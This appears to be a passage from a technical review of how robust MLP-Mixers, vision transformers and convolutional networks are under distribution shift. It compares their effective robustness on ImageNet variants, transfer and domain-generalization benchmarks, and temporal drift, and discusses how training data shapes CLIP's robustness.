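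The published Mixer-B/16 had about the same clean accuracy as the SAM-trained version but a much larger lead, about 5 to 7.5 points depending on the baseline. The original recipe included mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and shifts in colour. Augmentation is the most likely source of much of the published Mixer's lead, but the evidence is indirect because the two comparisons use different ResNets and different sets of corruptions. A Mixer-B/16 that Chen and colleagues trained with strong augmentation reached 76.5% clean accuracy, but they reported results for it only on clean images.

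### Larger patches, higher effective robustness

The Mixers' effective robustness on ImageNet-C falls steadily as their patches get smaller. Among the base Mixers trained with SAM, clean accuracy rises from 72.4% to 77.4% and then 79.0% as the patch width shrinks from 32 to 16 to 8 pixels. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rises less at each step, from 46.2% to 48.8% and then 48.9%.

The networks with the largest patches are also the least accurate, so a wrong extrapolation could produce the same pattern. Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy avoids this problem. With SAM, Mixer-B/32 and Mixer-S/16 have clean accuracies of 72.4% and 72.9%, but Mixer-B/32, which has larger patches, is 4.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-C. Its larger size might explain this lead, since it has 60 million weights and Mixer-S/16 has 18 million. However, in a pair trained without SAM, the smaller network has the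 larger patches and is still more accurate on ImageNet-C. Mixer-S/16 and Mixer-B/8 have clean accuracies of 68.8% and 68.6%, and they score 35.6% and 32.0% on ImageNet-C. Patch size therefore seems to matter in its own right.

Patch size matters for convolutional networks too. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) took four variants of ResNet and replaced the first layers with a patch embedding like that of a ViT or Mixer. They trained every network for 300 epochs with the recipe of DeiT, a family of ViTs designed to learn from ImageNet alone, and added layers where necessary to keep computation similar. Patches of 4 pixels brought no consistent benefit. Patches of 16 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, but reduced the error on ImageNet-C by 4.0 to 5.8 points. They also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.3 to 3.5 points and on ImageNet-Sketch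 by 1.1 to 3.0.

Larger patches increased both the relative and the effective robustness of these networks, which is a stronger result than an increase in effective robustness alone. With 16-pixel patches, the four convolutional networks had ImageNet-C errors between 42.5% and 44.3%, about the same as the 42.8% of DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. A Mixer also starts with such patches, so part of its behaviour under corruption may come from the patches rather than from the absence of convolution. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of patch size, because larger patches also make the early layers work on a coarser grid, and either change could be responsible.

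Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, offer an explanation for one kind of corruption. Suppose every pixel has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the first layer averages blocks of k by k pixels. The average of k² independent errors has variance σ²/k², so doubling the patch width cuts the noise variance to a quarter. They also prove a bound that falls as 1/k² for a broader class of filters, provided the filters mainly pass smooth, large-scale patterns. A trained patch embedding has hundreds of filters, and those that pick out fine detail do not average noise away this way.

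The team also added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet test images and ranked 1,174 pretrained networks from timm before and after. ViT-B/32 trained with SAM rose 353 places and ViT-B/16 rose 169. ViT-B/16 was still almost six points more accurate under noise, falling from 80.2% to 57.1% while ViT-B/32 fell from 73.7% to 51.3%. ViT-B/32 also had more places to gain because it started lower in the ranking. As with Mixers, larger patches improved accuracy under noise relative to clean accuracy, but a user who expects noisy images would usually still choose the smaller patches.

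Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the base Mixers' effective robustness also falls as patches get smaller on ImageNet-R, whose images have no added noise. It drops from +3.6 to +1.0 to −1.9 points. Perhaps small patches make it easier to learn fine textures that help with photographs but are missing or different in other renditions. None of these experiments tests that idea directly.

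### New photographs and other renditions

ImageNet-V2 shows no such dependence on patch size. All six Mixers with SAM are between 1.2 and 1.7 points below the ResNets' line. This gap is small, but it is several times larger than the scatter of the twelve ResNets, which are all within about 0.3 points of their line.

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted covers networks with much lower clean accuracy and gives the same result, so extrapolation is not the cause. Measured against that line, the twelve ResNets have an effective robustness between −0.9 and −0.2 points. The twelve Mixers, with and without SAM, are between −2.7 and −1.2, so every Mixer is below every ResNet. Mixer-B/16 without SAM is the lowest. It scored 50.8% on ImageNet-V2, while the line predicts 53.5% from its clean accuracy of 66.4%.

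The size of the test set still limits what one can conclude. If exactly one of a Mixer and a ResNet is right on, say, 20% of the 10,000 photographs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.45 points. A deficit of 1.2 points would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the twelve Mixers are not independent confirmations, because all were tested on the same photographs. The deficits are just outside the one-point margin that Miller and colleagues conjecture for this shift, so they are evidence against the strictest version of the conjecture, but not against the broader claim that clean accuracy largely predicts shifted accuracy.

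The three ResMLP networks also lack convolution but were slightly above the line of Recht and colleagues, so the Mixers' deficit is not a general property of networks without convolution. It could come from the Mixer's token-mixing MLP, the simple preprocessing, or overfitting. Overfitting is consistent with the large deficit of the ordinary Mixer-B/16, which overfits badly. However, SAM removed much of the overfitting but only part of the deficit.

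The ImageNet-R values are less reliable because the paper doesn't give clean accuracy on that dataset's 200 classes, so the calculation uses accuracy on all 1,000. ResNet-50 scores only 22.2%, against 36.1% in the paper that introduced the dataset, probably because the networks could choose from all 1,000 labels instead of the 200 that occur. Both problems affect every network in the table, so they should distort comparisons between networks less than the absolute numbers, but an effective robustness of one or two points on ImageNet-R means little.

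Chen and colleagues also combined SAM with adversarial training, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R and lowered clean accuracy for all three architectures. Mixer-B/16 rose from 24.7% to 29.0% on ImageNet-R, while its clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 73.9%. ResNet-152 rose from 25.7% to 30.8% on ImageNet-R, and ViT-B/16 from 26.4% to 30.0%. Each of these gains is larger than any difference between the three architectures on that test set.

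### The transformers' remaining lead

The closest comparison in these experiments is between ViTs and Mixers with the same patch size. They were trained with the same optimizer for the same number of epochs, and differ mainly in how they exchange information between patches. On ImageNet-C, the ViT has higher effective robustness in all five pairs, by 1.8 to 2.8 points. For example, with SAM, ViT-B/16 has an effective robustness of +4.2 and Mixer-B/16 has +1.4.

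The ViTs' lead on ImageNet-C is also visible without extrapolation. ViT-S/16 with SAM has a clean accuracy of 78.1%, 0.7 points more than Mixer-B/16, but it scores 53.0% on ImageNet-C, while Mixer-B/16 scores 48.8%. Based on the ResNet line, the difference in clean accuracy explains only 1.3 of those 4.2 points. Attention appears to help somewhat with corruptions. The ViTs are also ahead on ImageNet-V2, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, but they have no consistent lead on ImageNet-R.

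The same paper includes two hybrids, in which a transformer processes the output of a ResNet-50. Trained with SAM, they reached 81.0% and 82.4% clean accuracy, and 57.2% and 61.0% on ImageNet-C. They are 2.6 and 3.4 points above the ResNet line, almost as far above it as the pure ViT-B/16. Both hybrids contain plenty of convolution, so convolution itself does not seem to be what limits the ResNets' robustness.

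### Aligned training in a larger benchmark

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 existing architectures, including two Mixers, on ImageNet with settings as similar as possible. They trained every network for 100 epochs on images with random crops, flips and colour changes. Most convolutional networks used SGD, but the transformers and Mixers used AdamW with a lower learning rate because their training would have failed with SGD. The team concluded that convolutional networks are the most robust to corruptions and other natural changes, followed by transformers and then Mixers.

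| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 41.4 | 2.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.7% | 30.0 | 3.9% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.6% | 26.6 | 2.7% |

Tang and colleagues define the ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, with errors relative to AlexNet's, but the published numbers look like plain accuracies. *CycleMLP* (2021), a paper on another MLP-based network, reports an mCE of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, which would give a score of about 23, not the published 41.4. The Mixer's score of 26.6 would mean an mCE of 73.4, better than that of the standard ResNet-50, which has far higher clean accuracy. If the scores are accuracies, ResNet-50's 41.4 is close to the 39.2% that Benz and colleagues measured.

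The ranking on ImageNet-C follows the ranking on clean images. The Mixer is 14.8 points behind ResNet-50 on corrupted images and 13.7 points behind on clean ones. Testing whether the Mixer is less robust than its clean accuracy predicts requires results for less accurate convolutional networks on the same benchmark. The text gives two such results, both for a version of MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones. Trained with SGD, this network reached 69.2% accuracy on clean images and 30.2% on ImageNet-C. With AdamW, it reached 73.6% and 36.5%.

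A line through these two points and ResNet-50 on logit axes has a slope of 1.36, close to the 1.31 from the twelve ResNets. It predicts 22.4% for the Mixer and 26.9% for the ViT, so their effective robustness relative to this convolutional trend is +4.2 and +3.1 points. However, the line is fitted to only three points, and the Mixer's clean accuracy is almost seven points below the lowest of them. If the shallower slope of 0.85 is used below 69.2%, the Mixer's effective robustness is only +1.5 points. Neither calculation supports the idea that the Mixer's architecture makes it unusually fragile, although its accuracy under this recipe is low.

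The ranking does not hold on ImageNet-A, where the Mixer beats ResNet-50 even though the Mixer's clean accuracy is much lower. This is weak evidence of robustness because ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 models misclassified.

### Augmentation helps the Mixer most

Tang and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised Mixer-B/16's score on ImageNet-C from 26.6 to 40.3 and ResNet-50's from 41.4 to 44.3. This narrowed the gap between the two architectures from 14.8 points to 4.

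Some of the Mixer's gain must come from higher clean accuracy, since augmentation also reduces overfitting. On the three-point line, an ImageNet-C accuracy of 40.3% corresponds to a clean accuracy of about 75.7%, which is 13 points more than the Mixer had without AugMix. Chen and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 76.5% with strong augmentation, but they trained for three times as many epochs. AugMix therefore probably also moved the Mixer further above the line.

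The team reports both accuracies for another experiment, "half adversarial training", in which each batch contains equal numbers of ordinary and adversarially altered images.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Expected from the three-point line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16, aligned recipe | 62.6% | 26.6 | 22.4 | +4.2 |
| Mixer-B/16, half adversarial | 68.3% | 38.4 | 29.0 | +9.4 |
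| ViT-B/16, aligned recipe | 66.7% | 30.0 | 26.9 | +3.1 |
| ViT-B/16, half adversarial | 70.0% | 42.3 | 31.2 | +11.2 |

Half adversarial training increased the clean accuracy, relative robustness and effective robustness of both the Mixer and the ViT. Effective robustness rose by about five points for the Mixer and about eight for the ViT, whereas the two architectures differ by only one point under the aligned recipe. In convolutional networks, half adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The effect of a recipe therefore depends on the architecture, and a single number can't describe the Mixer's robustness across recipes.

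### Are equal recipes fair recipes?

Tang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires training every architecture the same way. This prevents differences in augmentation from affecting the results, but a recipe can suit one architecture better than another. The aligned recipe is close to the usual one for ResNets and lacks most of the techniques developed to keep ViTs and Mixers from overfitting. When the team trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5. The convolutional ResNet-50 scored 41.4 on ImageNet-C, so it no longer had a lead.

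*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many weights, training both for 100 epochs. Bai, Mei and colleagues first trained each network with its usual recipe, then trained the ResNet with the transformer's recipe, and finally searched for the ResNet's best combination of optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
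|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, transformer recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 52.3 | 6.3% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 | 12.2% |

(They call the ImageNet-C error mCE, but like the scores of Tang and colleagues it appears to be a plain average. The same holds for the errors of Wang and colleagues, who give 42.8 for DeiT-S, whereas *CycleMLP* gives an AlexNet-relative value of 54.6.)

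With the usual recipes, the transformer leads the ResNet by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C. Training the ResNet with the transformer's recipe reduces the lead to 7.6 points, and the ResNet's own best recipe reduces it to 4.3. That best recipe keeps SGD and uses only two of the transformer's three augmentation methods. Copying the transformer's recipe works less well because it replaces SGD with AdamW, which worsens the ResNet's results by one point in clean accuracy and 2.4 points on ImageNet-C.

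Bai and colleagues conclude that differences in training are not the main reason for the transformer's lead. Their results support a weaker conclusion, at least for corruptions, because better training removed more than half of the gap. The best-trained ResNet also has 1.1 points less clean accuracy than DeiT-S, which corresponds to about two points on ImageNet-C at the slope of the twelve-ResNet line. At equal clean accuracy, the transformer's advantage would therefore be a little over two points. The advantage was similar after longer training of 300 epochs, when DeiT-S was 3.0 points ahead of ResNet-101 and DeiT-B was 2.8 points ahead of ResNet-200, with clean accuracies within 0.3 points in both cases.

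Another experiment in the paper supports architecture as an explanation for robustness. The team trained a ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S, and a DeiT-S to imitate those of a ResNet-50. Each student remained close to other networks of its own kind, with an ImageNet-C error of 54.2 for the ResNet and 49.3 for the transformer. This suggests that robustness does not come only from what a network learns to predict, since each student should then have resembled its teacher. The training used the transformer's recipe, which is not the best one for the ResNet, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, the patches may be responsible for much of it.

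Effective robustness makes unequal recipes less of a problem, because a recipe that only lowers a Mixer's accuracy does not lower its effective robustness. But methods such as AugMix and adversarial training can move a network off the line, so the reference networks need the same treatment before one can attribute the remaining distance to architecture. The comparison would need to train Mixers, transformers and a wide range of convolutional networks with each of several recipes, then test them on both clean and shifted images. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, or to have repeated the Mixer training of either group from 2021. Kim and colleagues come closest in scale, but their controlled training used ResNets on small datasets, and the only shift they studied was added noise.

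## Fine-tuning MLP-Mixers on other image datasets

The experiments so far tested networks on ImageNet's categories. Many users instead fine-tune a pretrained network, continuing its training on images from their own task. Clean accuracy is then accuracy on new images from the fine-tuning distribution, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on images from another distribution with the same labels. Fine-tuned Mixers tend to have low shifted accuracy, but on most tasks their low clean accuracy explains it.

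### Nine architectures on ten tasks

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. They grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks and formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and another for testing under distribution shift. PACS, for example, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, so a network fine-tuned on photos can be tested on sketches. The images in DomainNet and OfficeHome also vary in style.

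All nine architectures came from timm with weights trained on ImageNet. Three are convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and EfficientNetV2), and three are transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). The other three (Mixer-B/16, ResMLP and gMLP) use neither convolution nor attention, and gMLP mixes patches through a multiplicative gate. The ViT had an advantage because it had first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The Mixer is timm's standard version, apparently with the same weights that Benz and colleagues tested.

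The team fine-tuned each network for 10 or 100 epochs at two learning rates, with RandAugment, AugMix or no extra augmentation. They trained either the whole network or only its final classifier, on the full dataset or on 10 or 100 images per class. To compare architectures, they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution, as a user without shifted images would have to.

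The table gives clean and shifted error, in percent.

| Network | PACS | DomainNet | Camelyon17 | All 172 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 3.3 / 33.3 | 31.6 / 70.3 | 2.2 / 15.6 | 10.1 / 36.4 |
| Swin | 4.8 / 39.3 | 34.0 / 71.8 | 2.6 / 13.7 | 11.1 / 37.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.3 / 41.5 | 37.8 / 73.6 | 2.4 / 14.8 | 12.4 / 38.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 / 49.9 | 35.9 / 74.9 | 3.6 / 19.5 | 12.4 / 40.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5.3 / 46.9 | 36.9 / 73.4 | 3.9 / 19.4 | 12.9 / 40.7 |
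| gMLP | 7.0 / 43.4 | 40.4 / 75.3 | 4.1 / 21.4 | 14.0 / 41.3 |
| ResMLP | 6.6 / 46.5 | 39.8 / 76.4 | 3.2 / 15.7 | 13.4 / 41.3 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 9.1 / 46.9 | 43.3 / 78.5 | 2.5 / 15.4 | 14.2 / 42.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 6.1 / 52.3 | 38.7 / 78.8 | 3.6 / 16.9 | 14.5 / 44.3 |

The Mixer has the second-highest average error on both clean and shifted images. These averages weight every pair equally, and 90 of the 172 pairs come from one task, SVIRO, which consists of computer-generated images of the rear seats of cars. The Mixer still ranks eighth of nine on shifted images when each of the ten tasks has equal weight.

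### A larger gap is not lower effective robustness

As on ImageNet, the difference between clean and shifted error is a poor guide to robustness. DeiT is much more accurate than the Mixer on clean images in both OfficeHome and DomainNet, so their gaps are not directly comparable. Judged by the gaps alone, the Mixer would look less robust than DeiT on OfficeHome, where its error rises by 25.7 points under the shift and DeiT's by 20.9, but more robust on DomainNet, where its error rises by 35.2 points and DeiT's by 38.7.

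Effective robustness requires a baseline for each task. Three convolutional networks are too few to fit a reliable line, so the baseline here is fitted to all eight other architectures. The fit uses the average accuracies that Wenzel and colleagues report, on logit axes. The values below therefore measure how far the Mixer departs from the other networks as a group. The last column gives the lowest and highest values among those eight.

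| Task | What changes | Mixer's effective robustness | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Image style | +0.2 | −3.2 to +3.2 |
| DomainNet | Image style | +0.1 | −3.1 to +1.5 |
| PACS | Image style | +6.2 | −6.4 to +5.0 |
| VLCS | Source of the photos | −0.8 | −2.4 to +3.5 |
| FMoW | Year of satellite images | −0.8 | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | −1.4 | −3.3 to +3.8 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | −3.7 | −1.4 to +2.8 |
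| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.4 | −1.7 to +1.6 |

On OfficeHome and DomainNet, the Mixer's accuracy under distribution shift is almost exactly what its clean accuracy predicts, although the gaps give opposite impressions. It differs from the prediction by more than two points only on PACS and Terra Incognita.

On PACS, the Mixer has the highest clean error of the nine networks, so estimating its effective robustness requires extrapolating the line. However, a direct comparison with ResNet-50 supports the same conclusion, since the Mixer's clean error is 3.7 points higher but its shifted error is 3.0 points lower. The three convolutional networks are all below the PACS line, while the other five networks in the fit are above it. Something the Mixer shares with transformers, such as processing images in patches, may therefore help when the style changes, though differences in pretraining could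 also produce this pattern.

Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from different camera locations, shows the opposite. The Mixer's clean error of 17.2% is slightly lower than that of any of the three convolutional networks, but its shifted error of 73.7% is the highest of the nine. A general weakness at new locations is unlikely, because the Mixer's result on iWildCam, which also tests wildlife recognition at new camera locations, is well within the range of the other architectures.

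All these values are rough. Each is based on averages, sometimes over 30 pairs of datasets, and the lines can differ from pair to pair. Camelyon17 has only one pair, and the standard error of the Mixer's shifted error there is 2.9 points.

### When clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues plotted clean against shifted accuracy for all 172 pairs and found four patterns, which depended mostly on the task:

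- On OfficeHome and DomainNet, shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy, as the work of Miller and colleagues would suggest.
- On SVIRO and Camelyon17, networks with almost the same clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line.
- On some Terra Incognita pairs, every network did badly under the shift, whatever its clean accuracy.
- On other Terra Incognita pairs, the points formed a cloud with no clear trend.

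PACS and VLCS had a mixture of the first two patterns. The Mixer thus lies on the trend line for the two tasks with the most consistent trends. Its deficit is on Terra Incognita, where clean accuracy is a poor predictor for any network.

The team doubts that a vertical pattern arises only because the clean test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, the same networks should do best under every such shift, but their order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to another. The team never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as clean accuracy rose, so they recommend maximizing clean accuracy even where it predicts shifted accuracy poorly.

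Clean error was the best predictor of shifted error among the measures available without shifted data, with an average rank correlation of 0.49 across the tasks. Error on artificially corrupted images had a correlation of 0.44, but this fell to 0.01 after adjusting for clean error, so corruptions were again a poor substitute for natural shifts.

Accuracy on ImageNet itself remained among the strongest predictors after the adjustment, while accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets added little. This may partly explain the Mixer's low rank, since its ImageNet accuracy is fairly low.

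Wenzel and colleagues conclude that architecture can make a difference, citing the ViT, which did worse than DeiT and Swin despite having more pretraining data. But they warn that each architecture came with its own pretraining recipe, which prevents any firm conclusion about inductive bias. Fine-tuning all nine networks the same way does not remove those differences in pretraining.

### Learning from several image styles

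Research on domain generalization uses many of the same datasets differently. Researchers train a network on several image styles at once, then test it on a style it has never seen. On PACS, they train on three of the four styles, test on the fourth, and average the results over the four possible test styles.

Two papers that propose Mixer-like networks for this problem disagree about how well MLP-based networks generalize. *FAMLP* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2022) states that they transfer less well to varied tasks than convolutional networks and transformers of the same size. *ALOFT* (Guo, Wang et al., 2023) claims that they generalize better than convolutional networks because they capture the overall structure of an image.

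Their explanations also conflict. Both groups separate images or features into low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies, which are rapid changes such as edges and fine detail. Zheng and colleagues say that MLP layers let through too much high-frequency information, which they consider specific to each style. Guo and colleagues instead associate high frequencies with shape, which stays the same across styles, and low frequencies with style-specific texture. In their tests, MLP-based networks clearly outperformed methods built on ResNet-18 on images containing only high frequencies, but performed similarly on images containing only low frequencies.

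Each group then built a network based on its own theory, and both worked. FAMLP learns to filter its features by frequency and reaches 90.1% on PACS. ALOFT randomly alters the low frequencies during training and reaches 91.6%. These results can't settle which explanation is correct, especially since FAMLP also uses extra augmentation and learns from an averaged copy of itself. Neither result is evidence about an ordinary Mixer. ALOFT is based on GFNet, which mixes information across the image with learned frequency filters, and the frequency comparison tested GFNet and two other designs but no Mixer.

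Guo and colleagues' results for a plain Mixer-B hardly support their general claim. On PACS, it averages 80.8%, against 81.2% for a ResNet-50 with less than half as many weights. It does better than the ResNet on art paintings (85.0% against 81.3%) but worse on sketches (65.7% against 69.8%). If the Mixer's advantage were better use of shape, it should show most clearly on sketches, which have little texture. ResMLP and gMLP do better than the Mixer on PACS, with 83.5% and 84.2%.

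The results also vary greatly between papers. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested twelve networks on four of these benchmarks in *Towards Unified and Effective Domain Generalization*. Their Mixer-B/16 scores 75.8% on PACS and 52.4% on OfficeHome, while Guo and colleagues report 80.8% and 69.3%. The 17-point difference on OfficeHome for the same design is much larger than most differences between architectures, probably because the training settings or pretrained weights differed. Even for a plain ResNet-50 on PACS, the three papers report 81.2%, 82.9% and 84.1%.

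Averaged over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, the Mixer-B/16 of Zhang and colleagues scores 57.2%, ResNet-50 67.6% and DeiT 73.5%. Their larger Mixer-L/16 reaches about 67%, close to ResNet-50. The published Mixers rank the other way on ImageNet, with B/16 ahead of L/16, perhaps because the pretraining data differed.

The team's own method adapts a network to unlabelled test images by making its predictions more confident while keeping its features close to the original ones. Mixer-B/16 gained the most of the twelve networks, rising 8.4 points to 65.6%, but it remained below the unadapted ResNet-50.

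In their comparisons, Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on the unseen style or location, which is not enough to calculate effective robustness. Wenzel and colleagues report in-distribution accuracy as well. Their data partly support the claim of Guo and colleagues for PACS, where gMLP, ResMLP and the Mixer all have lower shifted error than ResNet-50. On OfficeHome, only gMLP has lower shifted error than ResNet-50, and over all 172 pairs, none of the three does.

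### Change over time

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) explicitly order architectures by the strength of their prior. They trained networks to predict sex from 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, a period over which hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed. For each year, they trained on all portraits up to that year and tested on held-out portraits from that year and on all portraits from later years.

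They compared plain MLPs, convolutional networks, ResNets and ViTs, each in three sizes, but not Mixers. Their MLP flattens the whole image into one list of numbers and uses no patches or shared weights, so its prior is even weaker than a Mixer's.

| Network | Same year | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| Large MLP | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 |
| Large ViT | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 |
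| Large ResNet | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 |
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a strong prior makes networks degrade faster. They think convolution helps a network find the small details that best separate the classes in one period, and that those details are the first to stop being informative. They also conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness over time.

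That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy. Ranking all twelve trained networks by same-year accuracy gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on later years. A straight line through the twelve points, without any rescaling, has an r² of about 0.996:

later accuracy ≈ 0.74 × same-year accuracy + 10.2 points

Every network is within one point of this line. The small MLP has the smallest drop, but its effective robustness is only +0.9 points, and the large convolutional network's is +0.4. Because the slope is less than one, more accurate networks lose more points even when they are exactly on the line. With two classes, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so the small MLP also had much less accuracy to lose. The nine frozen pretrained networks in the study are within two points of the same line.

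Results varied around these averages. Holzinger and Colletti found that the networks' order changed on the most distant years, where all of them performed close to chance. The architectures also differ in capacity, and the smallest MLP, convolutional network and ResNet each had a smaller drop than their larger versions. Even so, networks with no built-in image structure and networks with a strong convolutional prior follow nearly the same trend on average, as they did on CIFAR-10.

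## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Wenzel and colleagues could not tell how much of their results was due to architecture, because each of their nine architectures was pretrained differently. Other researchers have changed the training images while keeping the architecture fixed. They found that more images from the same source only move a network along the line. Images from a new source can lift it far above, in one case by about 30 points on sketches. No architectures compared so far differ by nearly that much. These experiments used convolutional networks and transformers, so they apply to Mixers only indirectly.

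### More images from the same source

Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging in size from half of the images to one thirty-second (about 40,000). Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but effective robustness did not change. They then trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested every network on the 125 classes that all had seen. Accuracy again changed without a change in effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with subsets as small as 1% of the training set.

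These experiments cover only datasets up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues point out that dataset size might matter once accuracy on ordinary images is close to its maximum. A random subset also contains the same kinds of photographs as the whole, while real datasets usually grow by adding new kinds.

The networks in their survey that had trained on much larger datasets give mixed results on ImageNet-V2:

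| Network | Larger training set | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images (JFT-300M) | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million images (JFT-300M) | −0.23 |

The largest gain came from pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which is the smallest dataset at about 14 million images. One of the two networks trained on JFT-300M is above the line and the other is below it, although they also differ in training method. Dataset size therefore appears to be a poor predictor of effective robustness. All four values are also small, given that standard networks trained on ImageNet alone differ by almost two points.

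Gains on renditions are much larger. On ImageNet-R, networks trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though some gained little. Without extra data, a network that combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise from its features reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of +5.7.

### Five explanations for CLIP's robustness

The best-known case of high effective robustness is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training with a contrastive loss makes each image's list similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose prompt is most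 similar. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on labelled images from the task.

Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, its distribution, language in training, prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. They left out architecture because CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its robustness.

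"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out training set size as the cause of CLIP's robustness, based on the subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues. Testing the effect of language required images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the researchers looked up their original titles, descriptions and tags. They removed images outside the standard ImageNet training set and text containing profanity, which left 463,622 captioned images, called ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of these images, the text includes the name of the class.

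The team then trained two ResNet-50s on these images, one as the image encoder of a CLIP model and one as an ordinary classifier. The classifier was much more accurate (48.7% against 31.5%), so a fair comparison requires classifiers trained on fewer images.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
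| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Interpolating between the two classifiers gives the expected accuracy on each shift for a classifier that scores 31.5% on ImageNet. The CLIP model scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below the expected accuracy on three of the shifts and 2.2 points above it on ObjectNet. Language supervision therefore did not make this network more robust overall.

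Half a million captions may be too few to learn much from language. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from all 400 million captions, and training only the image network on ImageNet-Captions. Clean accuracy rose to 38.3%, but the model stayed within two points of the interpolated classifier on all four shifts.

Their other main experiment removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They started with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that matches differently altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while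 a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the trend for networks trained on ImageNet.

Prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred tests with different wordings, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

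Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution matters most for robustness and that the other factors contribute little or nothing. Their evidence is good, since they ruled out the alternatives and showed that training on two different sets of images leads to different robustness. They attribute the effect to the greater diversity of CLIP's training images, but they did not measure diversity or vary it separately. YFCC and OpenAI's web data differ from ImageNet in many other ways. For example, they may contain more images like those in the shifted tests.

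### Sketches in the training data

ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for a network trained only on photographs, but the web also contains many sketches. LAION-400M, an open dataset of captioned web images, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

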